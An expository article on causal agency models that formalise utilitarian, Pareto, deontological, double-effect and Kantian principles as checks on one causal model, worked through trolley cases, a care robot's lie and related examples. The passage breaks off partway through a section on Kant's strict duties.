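# Causal agency models: stating several ethical principles as checks on one causal model

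## Causal models and the principles to be expressed in them

A causal agency model is a formal description of a choice. It lists the actions open to an agent, their possible consequences, the equations that connect the two, what the agent intends by each action, and a number for how good or bad each action and consequence is. Philosophers usually state ethical principles in prose and argue about them by example. With a causal agency model, they can write several principles as tests that an action passes or fails, and apply them all to the same description. When an action passes one test and fails another, they can find the number, intention or causal link that explains the difference.

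The examples come mostly from moral philosophy, especially the trolley problem. The mathematics uses methods that computer scientists and philosophers had already developed for representing causal dependence.

### Three trolley cases

Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, with a tram driver who must choose between running down five people and running down one. Most later writers use the versions from Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985).

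In the switch case, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track. A bystander can throw a switch and send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. Thomson holds that the bystander may do this, though she grants that some people feel uneasy about it.

In the footbridge case, the bystander is standing on a bridge over the track, next to a very heavy man whose body would stop the trolley. There is no switch, but if the bystander pushes the man into the trolley's path, he will die and the five will live. Everyone Thomson asked about this case said that pushing him would be wrong.

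In the loop case, the side track from the switch case curves round and rejoins the main one. A trolley sent down it would reach the five from the other side, but the one workman on the loop is heavy enough to stop it. Thomson thinks the bystander may still throw the switch, since an extra bit of track can hardly make a major moral difference. However, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, cite work by John Mikhail in which people typically judged the loop case less permissible than the switch case.

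In all three cases, one person dies if the bystander acts and five die otherwise. The cases differ in the part that the one person plays in the rescue. Thomson considers testing whether an agent uses someone by asking if the agent could still have saved the five had the one gone out of existence just before the agent started. In the switch case, the agent could still have saved them, and nobody would have died. The workman's death is a side effect, a consequence that does nothing to bring the rescue about. On the footbridge, the agent could not have saved them, because only the heavy man can stop the trolley. His being hit is a means, a consequence through which the good result comes.

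In the loop case, the bystander performs the same physical act as in the switch case, yet needs the victim just as much as in the footbridge case. Anyone who condemns the shove because it uses a person must also condemn turning the trolley in the loop case, or find some further difference. Thomson concludes that "using" cannot explain the difference between the switch and footbridge cases, and turns to rights. She argues that shoving a man off a bridge infringes a right of his even if he comes to no harm, whereas turning a trolley onto a track does not in itself infringe anyone's rights.

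### What each principle depends on

Under utilitarianism, whether an action is permissible depends only on how good its results are, not on the agent's intentions or the means used. In the version given in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017), an action is permissible if and only if no available alternative has a higher total utility, where utility is a number for how good or bad something is. If only deaths count, and each counts equally, the three trolley cases are equivalent and the bystander should act in all of them.

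According to deontological views such as Kant's, some kinds of act are wrong in themselves, whatever good they do. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a care robot falsely tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he starts exercising. He believes it, exercises and gets healthy. A consequentialist can count something against the lie only by finding a bad consequence, such as Mr Smith's false belief, whereas a deontologist can treat the lying itself as bad. The deontologist's judgment then depends heavily on how one describes the act. "Throwing a switch" sounds harmless, unlike "shoving a man off a bridge", but "killing someone" describes the act in all three trolley cases.

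The principle of double effect takes in the act, the results, the intention and the causal route from one to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas on self-defence. Aquinas argued that a person may kill an attacker provided that the aim is to save one's own life, with the attacker's death lying outside that aim, and provided that the force is not out of proportion to it. Among later formulations the encyclopedia gives that of Joseph Mangan (1949), who required four conditions to hold together:

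1. The action in itself is good or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad effect.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

A second formulation, from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, adds that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so.

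The standard illustration of the second and third conditions is a pair of bombers. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's will. The other bombs a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Even if the same number of people are certain to die in both raids, defenders of the principle condemn the first pilot and may excuse the second, but only if the military gain is large enough to satisfy the fourth condition. People often forget that condition and think double effect permits any harm that the agent foresaw but did not intend. In a good counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on double effect, a doctor cannot justify treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by calling the death a side effect.

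Throwing the switch satisfies all four conditions if saving five lives is a grave enough reason to permit one death. The shove from the footbridge fails the third condition. Throwing the switch in the loop case also fails it if being hit by the trolley counts as the bad effect, and a defender of the principle who shares Thomson's view of the loop would then have to reconcile the two. How much a failure matters depends on the version of the principle. In traditional Catholic applications, the ban on killing an innocent person as a means is absolute. Weaker, secular versions require a stronger justification for a harm used as a means than for the same harm as a side effect.

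Checking these conditions mechanically requires a value for the act itself (the first condition), a list of what the agent intends (the second), and a way to compare values (the fourth). These are fairly easy to write down, though it may be hard to decide what they should be. The third condition, however, requires a theory of causation, because "by means of" is a causal notion and checking it involves deciding what brought about what.

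### Structural equations and interventions

Causal models go back to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). The deterministic kind has two ingredients. Variables stand for the things that can vary, and structural equations are rules that fix the value of one variable from the values of others. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, use a reader at a light switch as their example. Every variable in it is either true or false, and there are two equations:

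- light on := press and not bulb broken
- can read := light on

The remaining two variables, "press" and "bulb broken", get their values from outside the model. "Press" is the agent's action, and "bulb broken" is a background condition. If the agent presses the switch and the bulb is intact, the first equation makes "light on" true and the second makes "can read" true. If the bulb is broken, pressing the switch has no effect.

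The sign ":=" expresses dependence in one direction, so whether the agent can read depends on the light, but not the reverse. A graph of the model has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it. Here, arrows run from "press" and "bulb broken" to "light on", and from "light on" to "can read". This graph is acyclic, which means that no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. Acyclic models are convenient because their equations always have exactly one solution. One first computes the variables that depend only on outside values, then those that depend on the first batch, and so on. If two variables each depended on the other, there might be several solutions or none.

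A model also leaves things out. The light-switch equations, for example, omit the power supply and hold only as long as there is one. Modellers normally assume that whatever they omit stays at values that make the equations correct.

The equations are causal because of how they behave under an intervention. Intervening on a variable means setting it to a chosen value and crossing out its own equation, while leaving all the others alone. If nobody has pressed the switch and we set "light on" to true, as though someone had wired the bulb to a battery, the second equation still makes "can read" true, but "press" stays false. An onlooker who sees the light on will infer that somebody pressed the switch, but the person who wired the bulb would not. The effects of an intervention travel only forward along the arrows. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal models points out that a randomised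 drug trial works on the same idea, because a coin toss decides who takes the drug and so overrides education, insurance and everything else that would normally decide it.

Interventions also make Thomson's question about the vanishing workman precise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner model the switch case with two equations, in words "five die := not pull" and "one dies := pull". If the agent pulls the lever and we intervene so that the one man survives, the five still live, because their equation contains only the lever. The man's death therefore did not help save them. In the loop case the equation for the five has to be different, something like "five die := not man hit", with "man hit := pull". If the agent pulls the lever and we intervene so that the trolley misses the man, the five die.

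### But-for causes and the waiting backup

The simplest definition of a cause in such a model is the but-for cause, which lawyers also use. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. In terms of interventions, this means that the event and the outcome both happened, and that setting the event to false makes the outcome false. When the bulb is intact and the agent presses the switch, the press and the intact bulb are both but-for causes of the agent's being able to read, and the definition does not rank them.

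It fails when a backup is waiting. In the example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. Billy stands by with a rock of his own and would have thrown it if Suzy had not. The equations are:

- Billy throws := not Suzy throws
- bottle shatters := Suzy throws or Billy throws

Suzy broke the bottle, but her throw is not a but-for cause of its shattering. Under Billy's equation, he throws if she doesn't, so the bottle would have shattered anyway.

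This matters for ethics. Lindner and Bentzen mention an agent who shoots a man already about to die from poison he had taken a minute earlier. The shot is not a but-for cause of the death, so a principle that forbids causing a death would not forbid the shooting on that ground if it used this definition.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a wider definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. The simplest version is later and Halpern's own. In it, as Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, explains, one may hold chosen facts at their actual values while removing the supposed cause. Billy did not in fact throw, so one may hold him to that:

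| | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Bottle shatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | no | yes |
| Remove Suzy's throw | no | yes | yes |
| Remove Suzy's throw, hold Billy to not throwing | no | no | no |

The last row shows that Suzy's throw is an actual cause. The full definition has three clauses. First, the event and the outcome both happened. Second, there is some set of other variables such that changing the event while holding these at their actual values prevents the outcome. Third, the cause contains nothing superfluous; otherwise, "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" would qualify as the cause of a fire. The set of variables held fixed may be empty, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

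A small change to the story makes trouble. Suppose that both children throw and Suzy's rock merely gets there first. Holding Billy's throw at its actual value is now no help, because he did throw. With only the two throws and the bottle in the model, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, and on the 2015 definition neither throw alone is a cause; only the pair of them is. The remedy is to add two variables for whose rock hits:

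- Suzy's rock hits := Suzy throws
- Billy's rock hits := Billy throws and not Suzy's rock hits
- bottle shatters := Suzy's rock hits or Billy's rock hits

Billy's rock did not hit an intact bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No similar choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever he does. The verdict has changed because the model now describes the same events in more detail. This dependence on the modeller's choice of variables is a real weakness of the approach, and it also affects any ethical principle built on it.

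Unlike the 2015 version, the two earlier versions allowed other variables to take values that they did not actually have (Billy not throwing, say, when he did), so they needed an extra condition to exclude false causes. The 2001 condition was too weak. Suppose that A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with a different gun. The 2001 definition counted A's loading of the unused gun as a cause of the death. The 2005 revision blocked this result, and the 2015 version avoids it more simply, by not allowing the supposition that B shot.

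None of the three definitions gets every case right. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin who adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. All three definitions make the antidote a cause of the survival, though the bodyguard only cancelled a danger that he himself had set off. Halpern admits that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that his is useful. Even so, *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes structural equations as currently the most popular way to connect causation with claims about what would have happened otherwise. Lindner and Bentzen use only but-for causes in their ethical models, as do Lindner and colleagues, because they say their examples need nothing more.

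### Adding intentions and values

A causal model of this kind contains no intentions or values, so it cannot express double effect on its own. Martin Mose Bentzen, of the Technical University of Denmark, added both in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016). The paper sets out a formal semantics with actions, causes, intentions and utilities, and applies it to a robot dilemma that Alan Winfield and colleagues had studied. Double effect then permits an action if and only if a certain formula is true in the model, which a computer can check once someone has built the model.

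Causal agency models combine Pearl's existing work on causal graphs with the philosopher John Horty's logic of agency, which describes what agents bring about by their choices. Bentzen explains how the two fit together in a companion abstract, *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (2016). Actions are at the root of the graph, and once every agent's action is fixed, the equations determine all the consequences. An intention is a set of consequences, so an unintended side effect is any consequence of the action outside that set.

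Bentzen designed the framework for both the principle of double effect and a causal version of Pareto optimisation, under which an agent should make things better for most of those involved without making them worse for anyone. He thought the Pareto rule was right for robots in most civilian settings. He allowed the less strict principle of double effect for disasters and war, and plain utilitarianism in very remote cases. He acknowledged that precise criteria for telling these settings apart are difficult to find.

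## How one causal model supports several permissibility checks

Bentzen's plan to use different principles in different settings needs software that can apply more than one. Lindner and colleagues, including Bentzen, provide it in a library called HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"). Each principle in HERA is a logical formula, or permissibility check, that is true for the options the principle permits.

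### The six components

Formally, a causal agency model is a tuple (A, C, F, I, u, W), which means a list of six items in a fixed order:

- A is the set of action variables, such as "throw" and "refrain".
- C is the set of consequence variables, such as "one dies". Like the action variables, they are either true or false.
- F is the set of structural equations, one for each consequence.
- I gives, for each action, the set of things that the agent intends in performing it.
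- u gives each action and each consequence a whole number for how good or bad it is.
- W is the set of options. Each option makes exactly one action true and the others false.

An option fixes only the actions. The equations, which must be acyclic, then determine all the consequences, so a model with two actions has two possible outcomes. These models have no separate variables for facts outside the agent's control, such as a broken bulb, so the modeller has to build them into the equations. Lindner and Bentzen add a set B of background variables for such facts. Dennis (2024) does the same in *Specifying Agent Ethics* for Juno, a re-implementation of HERA.

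Each set of intentions must include the action itself, because the agent acts on purpose, and cannot contain both a thing and its opposite. The action must also causally influence every consequence in the set, so a bystander cannot throw a switch intending to change the weather.

The definition assigns utilities only to actions and consequences, but the worked examples also require them for consequences that do not occur, such as +5 for the survival of five people. The utility of several things together is the sum of their utilities.

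Checks that involve causation use the but-for test, and Causes(x, y) means that x is a but-for cause of y under the option in question. Lindner and colleagues call everything that an action causes in this sense a "direct consequence", even if it is several steps down a causal chain. Their printed definition of an intervention mistakenly keeps all other variables at their original values, which would prevent any change from spreading to later variables. The examples need the usual definition, which Lindner and Bentzen give.

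### Four formulas

For the utilitarian check, let cons(w) be everything that holds among the consequences under option w, including things like "five survive". Option w is permissible if and only if

u(cons(w)) ≥ u(cons(v)) for every available option v.

The utilitarian check permits an option when no alternative has a higher total utility. It uses the model's equations only to determine what happens under each option, so two models with the same outcomes and utilities get the same verdict, even if the outcomes have different causes. The University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics*, a set of slides for a practical class on HERA, describes this as an act-utilitarian reading that doesn't distinguish between doing harm and allowing it.

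For the Pareto check, let Good(w) be the set of consequences with positive utility that hold under w, and Bad(w) the set of those with negative utility. Option v dominates option w if

Good(w) ⊆ Good(v) and Bad(v) ⊆ Bad(w), and at least one of the two pairs of sets is not equal.

Option v dominates option w if v keeps every good consequence of w, adds no bad one, and is better in at least one respect. An option is permissible if and only if no other option dominates it. The size of a utility doesn't matter, so a consequence with utility −1 counts as much as one with −1,000.

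The deontological check on an action a is the shortest:

u(a) ≥ 0.

One principle permits an action if it is good or neutral in itself, whatever its consequences. The 2017 HERA paper includes this condition only as one part of double effect. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, by Lindner and Möllney, makes it a separate principle, defined on the same six components. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) applies it to every action in a plan, and *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) keeps it under the name "(act-)deontology".

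The double-effect check has five conditions, and an action a must meet all of them:

1. The act is good or neutral in itself: u(a) ≥ 0.
2. The agent intends nothing bad: u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended consequence c.
3. The agent intends something good: u(c) > 0 for at least one intended consequence c.
4. Nothing bad is a means to something good: there are no consequences c and d such that Causes(c, d), u(c) < 0 and u(d) > 0.
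5. The good outweighs the bad: the utilities of all the direct consequences of a add up to more than 0.

The deontological check is therefore the first condition of double effect. The second and third conditions split Mangan's requirement about intention in two. The fifth requires only a positive total, where Mangan requires a "proportionately grave reason". This is lenient enough that turning a trolley away from five people and onto four would pass, with −4 for the deaths and +5 for the rescue. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) starts from a stricter version, in which the good consequences must outweigh the bad "by a large amount".

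The fifth condition also doesn't compare an action with its alternatives. Suppose the bystander could stop the trolley with an emergency brake and harm nobody. Throwing the switch and killing the workman would still meet all five conditions. The utilitarian check would forbid it because braking scores +6 and throwing the switch only +4, and the Pareto check would forbid it because braking dominates. So double effect permits a needless death that utilitarianism forbids, even though people usually think double effect is the more restrictive principle. The version in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* would forbid throwing the switch, because it requires agents to get the good effect without the bad one if they can, but the HERA formula has no such clause.

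The fourth condition, on the other hand, is too broad because it applies to any bad consequence that leads to a good one, even if the agent has no interest in the good one. For example, a pilot might bomb a military target, foreseeing that civilians will die. If their deaths leave more food for the survivors, and the modeller gives the extra food a positive utility, the raid fails the condition even though the pilot never thought about food. Lindner and colleagues (2019) narrow the condition to harms that serve the agent's goal, which fits the traditional principle better.

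The checks use different parts of the model:

| Check | Other options | Equations (F) | Intentions (I) | Utilities (u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | compared | outcomes only | not used | consequences, by size |
| Pareto | compared | outcomes only | not used | consequences, by sign |
| Deontological | not compared | not used | not used | the act, by sign |
| Double effect | not compared | outcomes and causal links | used | the act and the consequences |

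Double effect is the only one of the four that needs intentions or causal links, so a modeller who applies it has to get both right. A modeller who cares only about total utility can leave I empty and write any equations that give the right outcomes.

### The switch case in numbers

Lindner and colleagues describe the switch case with two actions, "throw" and "refrain", and two equations:

- one dies := throw
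- five die := not throw

The utilities depend on how many people die or survive: −1 if the one workman dies, +1 if he survives, −5 if the five die and +5 if they survive. Both actions are neutral. An agent who throws the switch intends to throw it and to save the five.

| Option | One workman | Five workmen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw | dies (−1) | survive (+5) | +4 |
| Refrain | survives (+1) | die (−5) | −4 |

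The utilitarian check permits throwing the switch and forbids refraining. The Pareto check permits both, because each option has a good consequence that the other lacks. The five survive if the bystander throws the switch, and the one survives if the bystander refrains. The deontological check also permits both, since neither act itself has a negative value.

Throwing the switch also passes the double-effect check. The act itself has utility 0. The agent intends the survival of the five, which is good, and intends nothing bad. The workman's death is not a means of saving them, since the equation for their survival contains only "throw". The direct consequences of throwing are his death and their survival, which have a total utility of +4. Lindner and colleagues treat the check as inapplicable to refraining, which causes nothing in their model.

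The utilitarian check doesn't require positive numbers for survival, because the negative numbers already record who dies. Without the positive numbers, the totals would be −1 for throwing the switch and −5 for not throwing it, so throwing would still win. The double effect check does require them. If a modeller treats a rescue as merely preventing something bad and counts survival as 0, the agent who throws the switch intends nothing good, and the direct consequences add up to −1. The action then fails both the third condition and the fifth, and double effect forbids every rescue of this kind.

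### Changing one equation

The 2017 paper has no footbridge case, but its switch model needs little adapting. In the version below, which is not from the paper, the action is now "push", and the second equation is different:

- one dies := push
- five die := not one dies

Nothing else changes. The act is still neutral, the agent still intends to save the five, and the numbers for death and survival are the same. The two models now differ in only one of the following situations:

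| Situation | Does the one die? | Do the five die? (switch) | Do the five die? (footbridge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | yes | no | no |
| The agent refrains | no | yes | yes |
| The agent acts, but an intervention saves the one | no | no | yes |

The utilitarian and Pareto checks use only the first two rows, so their verdicts cannot change. The totals are +4 for pushing and −4 for refraining, and neither option dominates the other. The deontological check permits the push because the push itself has a utility of 0. The third row affects only the double effect check. If the heavy man survived the push, the five would die, so his death causes their survival. His death has negative utility and their survival has positive utility, so the push fails the fourth condition, though it meets the other four.

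Someone who accepts all these numbers can therefore justify approving of the switch and condemning the shove only by appealing to the causal structure. Another way to separate the two cases is to change a number. Lindner and colleagues give the push a utility of −1 in their own 2019 footbridge model because they assume that pushing someone is bad in itself. The push then fails the first and fourth conditions of double effect and the deontological check, but still passes the utilitarian check.

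If being hit counts as bad, the fourth condition cannot give Thomson's verdicts, because it forbids both the shove and turning the trolley in the loop case. The deontological check gives her verdicts on the switch, the footbridge and the loop, provided that "push" has a negative number and "throw" does not. Her reason for treating the two acts differently concerns rights and would have to come from outside the model.

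### The robot that lies

In the case of the care robot that tells Mr Smith it will go to the junkyard, the good result lies at the end of a chain:

- false belief := lie
- motivated := false belief
- exercises := motivated
- healthy := exercises

Lindner and colleagues assign a value of +5 to his health and −5 to his continued ill health. The robot intends the lie and his health, but none of the effects in between. A consequentialist would record what is wrong with lying by assigning −1 to the false belief, while a deontologist would assign it to the lie itself.

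Double effect forbids the lie in either case, but for different reasons. If the −1 is on the false belief, the act is neutral, the robot intends only good, and the direct consequences add up to +4, but the fourth condition fails because the false belief is a means to Mr Smith's health. If Mr Smith saw through the lie, he would not be motivated, would not exercise and would not get healthy. If the −1 is on the lie, none of its consequences is bad, so the fourth condition holds, but the first fails because the act itself is bad.

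| Check on lying | −1 on the false belief | −1 on the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permitted, +4 against −5 | permitted, +5 against −5 |
| Pareto | permitted | permitted |
| Deontological | permitted | forbidden |
| Double effect | forbidden by condition 4 | forbidden by condition 1 |

Moving the −1 from the false belief to the lie raises the utilitarian total for lying, because the formula adds up consequences and leaves out the value of the act. It also changes the Pareto verdict. With the −1 on the false belief, Mr Smith ends up either healthy and deceived or unhealthy and undeceived. Neither option dominates, and Lindner and colleagues report that the Pareto check permits both. By the same definitions, once the −1 is on the lie, lying has a good consequence and no bad one, so it dominates refraining, and the Pareto check forbids the robot to be honest. A modeller who moves the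 number to express a stricter view of lying therefore makes lying compulsory under a principle that considers only consequences. Comparing verdicts across principles requires checking that each principle takes into account the number meant to represent the objection.

### Why keep several principles

Lindner and colleagues give three reasons why the designers of a moral robot should keep several ethical principles instead of looking for the correct one and discarding the rest.

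They suggest that an action acceptable under several principles might be acceptable to more people. That depends on how independent the principles are, and these four are less independent than they look. An option that dominates another has at least as much good, no more bad, and an advantage somewhere, so it also has higher total utility. No option can therefore dominate one with the highest total, and any action that passes the utilitarian check also passes the Pareto check. Any action that passes double effect also passes the deontological check, because that check is the first condition of double effect. Passing all four checks therefore amounts to passing the utilitarian check and double effect. Those two use different information, so their agreement gives the action some support.

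A robot can also use disagreement between the principles as a sign that it should hesitate or ask a human. On the footbridge with a neutral push, three checks permit the action and one forbids it, but a robot with only the utilitarian check would push without detecting any conflict. Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed in exactly the cases that people rated as morally difficult. Whenever these two disagree, the Pareto check permits an option with lower total utility than some alternative, because switching to the alternative would make something worse. In the switch case, that option is refraining, because throwing the switch would kill the one workman.

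The model does not rank the principles, so a robot needs some other way to choose an action when they disagree. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) lists HERA among hybrid systems with an unspecified hierarchy. Leaving the ranking open is reasonable for a robot that advises people, because the people can decide. But a robot beside a railway track may have no time to ask, so its designers must choose a principle in advance, perhaps according to the kind of setting, as Bentzen proposed.

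The remaining reason is that designers can give robots different personalities by giving them different moral views. This has more to do with product design than with ethics, and it would not appeal to anyone who thinks only one of the principles is true. That person could still use the library with just the check for that principle.

Once a causal model exists, adding another principle takes little work, because each one is only another formula. For instance, Lindner and Möllney run a do-no-harm check on the same kind of model. It forbids any action that is a but-for cause of a bad consequence, so it forbids throwing the switch, which the other four checks permit. Building the model takes more work. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) credits HERA with much more ethical flexibility than other attempts, but raises the concern that a human must build the causal models beforehand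 and that the robot cannot revise them when its circumstances change. Lindner and colleagues also name the work of building the models as a limitation.

### Whether a negative number amounts to a duty

One objection to the deontological check is that assigning −1 to "lie" leaves out whom the duty not to lie is owed to, the reason for it, and any exceptions it may have. Kant, for example, offered a test meant for working out which acts are wrong, rather than starting with a list of bad acts.

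The complaint is stronger when a program has to explain its verdict. In *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), a plan that includes lying is impermissible because lying is bad. That reason is both necessary and sufficient, so the formula yields no other. Lindner and Möllney themselves doubt that such reasons are always appropriate. They borrow the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of someone visiting a friend in hospital. "Visiting you is not bad" would be a strange explanation, because the friend would hope to hear that the visitor cares.

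The modeller supplies the content of the duty, and the deontological check only applies it. In Lindner and Möllney's trolley example, a trolley threatens one person, and pulling a lever would send it towards one other person instead. Pulling the lever passes their deontological check because they have given it a neutral value. They note that many textbooks say deontology forbids pulling the lever in the trolley problem, and that a modeller can reproduce this verdict by giving the pull a negative value. Doing so makes sense for someone who thinks that pulling the lever and causing the person's death are the same act. The disagreement is then about how to describe what the agent does, and deontologists have to settle that before anyone writes a formula. For similar reasons, Lindner and colleagues (2019) do not require an act to be bad when its effects are bad. They leave it to the modeller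 to enforce such consistency, since for a deontologist acts are good or bad regardless of their effects.

This answers the objection that the deontological check, u(a) ≥ 0, misrepresents duties, because the check was never meant to explain where duties come from. It also means that the check only tests whether a number the modeller entered is negative. The utilitarian check starts from the modeller's numbers too, but it uses the equations to derive the outcomes, adds up the utilities and compares the options, so its result can surprise the modeller in a way that the deontological result can't. In practice, the deontological check is more useful as the first condition of double effect, where it can fail while the other four hold, than as a theory of its own.

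A negative utility resembles a duty in that no amount of good can outweigh it. A lie with utility −1 fails the check even if it would save a thousand lives. But a negative utility can express only an absolute ban, and many deontologists believe in duties that give way when enough is at stake. The check also cannot resolve conflicts between duties. Suppose a robot has promised one person to keep a secret and can keep it only by lying to another. If lying and breaking a promise both have negative utilities, the check forbids both options. Making one −1 and the other −5 would not help, because the check uses only the sign.

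Other formal treatments still need a duty but get it from a different source. The version of double effect in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* requires the agent to believe that the action is not forbidden, rather than assigning a number to the act. It assumes a hierarchy of actions that determines which ones are forbidden, and someone still has to provide that hierarchy. *Permissibility Under a Description* presents a system that works out which action descriptions apply to a robot's sequence of movements. With such a system, a modeller could mark lying as bad once, and the program would classify telling Mr Smith about the junkyard as a lie. That would save labour and leave the modeller less freedom to choose a harmless-sounding description, but the modeller would still have to supply the judgment that lying is bad.

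A check that goes further would need to derive an act's wrongness from other features of the situation. The Edinburgh slides list two kinds of deontological principle in HERA besides the act-focused kind. One focuses on the agent's intentions, and the other on the people the action affects.

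## Extending the model to Kant's humanity principle and to plans

A causal agency model does not represent individual people. It can record that the survival of five workmen is worth +5, but not that an outcome is good for one person and bad for another. Expressing a principle about how an agent treats each person therefore requires new components as well as a new formula. One such principle is Kant's formula of humanity, from 1785, which holds that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. Lindner and Bentzen extended the model to express it. They wanted a decision procedure that a robot could use, and they do not claim that theirs is the correct interpretation of Kant.

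### Goals, moral patients and effects on people

The extended model is a tuple (A, B, C, F, G, P, K, W). The actions, consequences and equations work as before, and an option now fixes the background variables B as well as the actions. Three more components are new:

- P is the set of moral patients, the people whose treatment matters in the situation. The agent is one of them.
- G gives the goals of each action.
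- K lists who gains or loses from what. The entry (drown, Alice, −), for instance, means that drowning is bad for Alice.

The extended model omits the utilities u and the intentions I. G plays much the same role as I, but K and u cannot replace each other. A utility of +1 for somebody's happiness does not record whose happiness it is, while K has signs but no sizes, so it cannot represent five deaths as worse than one. A modeller who wants a Kantian and a utilitarian verdict on the same case has to specify both u and K. Only the causal part of the model is common to all the principles. *A logic for instrumental obligation* (2025) similarly uses structural equations and interventions for causal reasoning and a separate structure for priorities.

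An agent who performs an action treats a person as an end if and only if two conditions hold:

1. At least one goal of the action is good for that person.
2. No goal of the action is bad for that person.

Lindner and Bentzen found "treating someone as a means" harder to pin down, and offer two readings. As in HERA's double-effect check, Causes(x, y) means that x is a but-for cause of y. An agent who performs action a treats person p as a means

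- on Reading 1, if there are some v and some goal g such that Causes(a, v), v affects p, and Causes(v, g);
- on Reading 2, if there is some v such that Causes(a, v) and v affects p.

Here v can be a consequence or the action itself, and its effect on p can be good or bad. Under Reading 1, the agent treats a person as a means if affecting that person helps the agent reach a goal. Under Reading 2, the agent treats everyone the action affects as a means, which includes everyone from Reading 1 and often others. Under either reading, the check permits an action if and only if the agent also treats as an end everyone it treats as a means.

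The two readings give different verdicts in the switch case. The bystander's goal is for the five to survive. The one workman's death does not help achieve that goal, so on Reading 1 he is not a means and the check permits throwing the switch. On Reading 2 he is a means simply because the trolley kills him, and since none of the bystander's goals is good for him, the check forbids throwing the switch. Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is closer to what people ordinarily mean, and Reading 2 to what some expect of a Kantian ethics. They leave the choice to the modeller, even though it decides the verdict in the most famous case in the literature.

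The definition of an end also has a gap. As printed, the first condition requires a goal to be on the list but does not require it to come about. An agent who shoves the heavy man off the footbridge could list the man's survival as a second goal, and would then count as treating him as an end while killing him. Lindner and Bentzen informally describe goals as some of the action's consequences, and the formal definition needs the same restriction.

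### Amputation and flowers

Suppose Bob will die unless he has his leg amputated. The model has one equation, "survives := amputate". The amputation is bad for Bob, his survival is good for him, and survival is the goal. Bob uses himself as a means, because something that affects him brings about the goal. But the goal is good for him, so he also treats himself as an end, and the Kantian check permits the operation.

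Double effect forbids the amputation because, strictly speaking, it never allows a bad means to a good end. As with the robot's lie, the amputation fails HERA's first condition if the negative number is assigned to the act, and the fourth if it is assigned to a consequence, here the loss of the leg. Few people would agree with this verdict, and the same reasoning would rule out a good deal of surgery. The formula doesn't represent people, so it can't account for the fact that the same person bears the harm and benefits from it.

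The flowers case goes the other way. Bob gives Alice flowers, and his only goal is that Celia will be happy when she sees how pleased Alice is. The equations are:

- Alice happy := give flowers
- Celia happy := Alice happy

Alice's happiness affects Alice and causes Bob's goal, so she is a means. Bob's only goal concerns Celia, so he has no goal that is good for Alice. The Kantian check therefore forbids the gift. Utilitarianism permits it, and so does double effect, since Bob intends something good and nothing bad happens to anyone. Lindner and Bentzen point out that no principle formalised before theirs could forbid an action that harms nobody.

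| Case | Kantian, Reading 1 | Kantian, Reading 2 | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| Footbridge | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Amputation | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Flowers for Alice | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |

If Bob adds Alice's happiness to his goals, the Kantian check permits the flowers, even though he buys the same bouquet and both women are just as happy as before. That may be true to Kant, who cared about the spirit in which people act. But it's awkward for a machine, because a designer can make a robot pass by adding every foreseeable benefit to its list of goals, and nothing in the model distinguishes goals that guide the robot's choices from goals that are only listed.

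The principle is also very demanding. On Lindner and Bentzen's account, a taxi passenger must have the driver's earnings as one of their goals, and someone who fights off a murderer must aim at something good for the murderer, such as keeping him out of jail.

The verdict depends heavily on the entries in K. Kant condemns suicide, and the check also forbids it when the agent's goal is death, on the ground that someone who no longer exists cannot benefit from it. If a modeller instead described the goal as relief from pain, and counted relief as good for the person, the same formula would permit suicide.

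### The talents case

Kant separates strict duties, such as not making false promises, from wider ones, such as helping others. The check handles the false promise well. Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice, intending never to repay her. His goal is to keep the money permanently, which is bad for her, so he does not treat her as an end.

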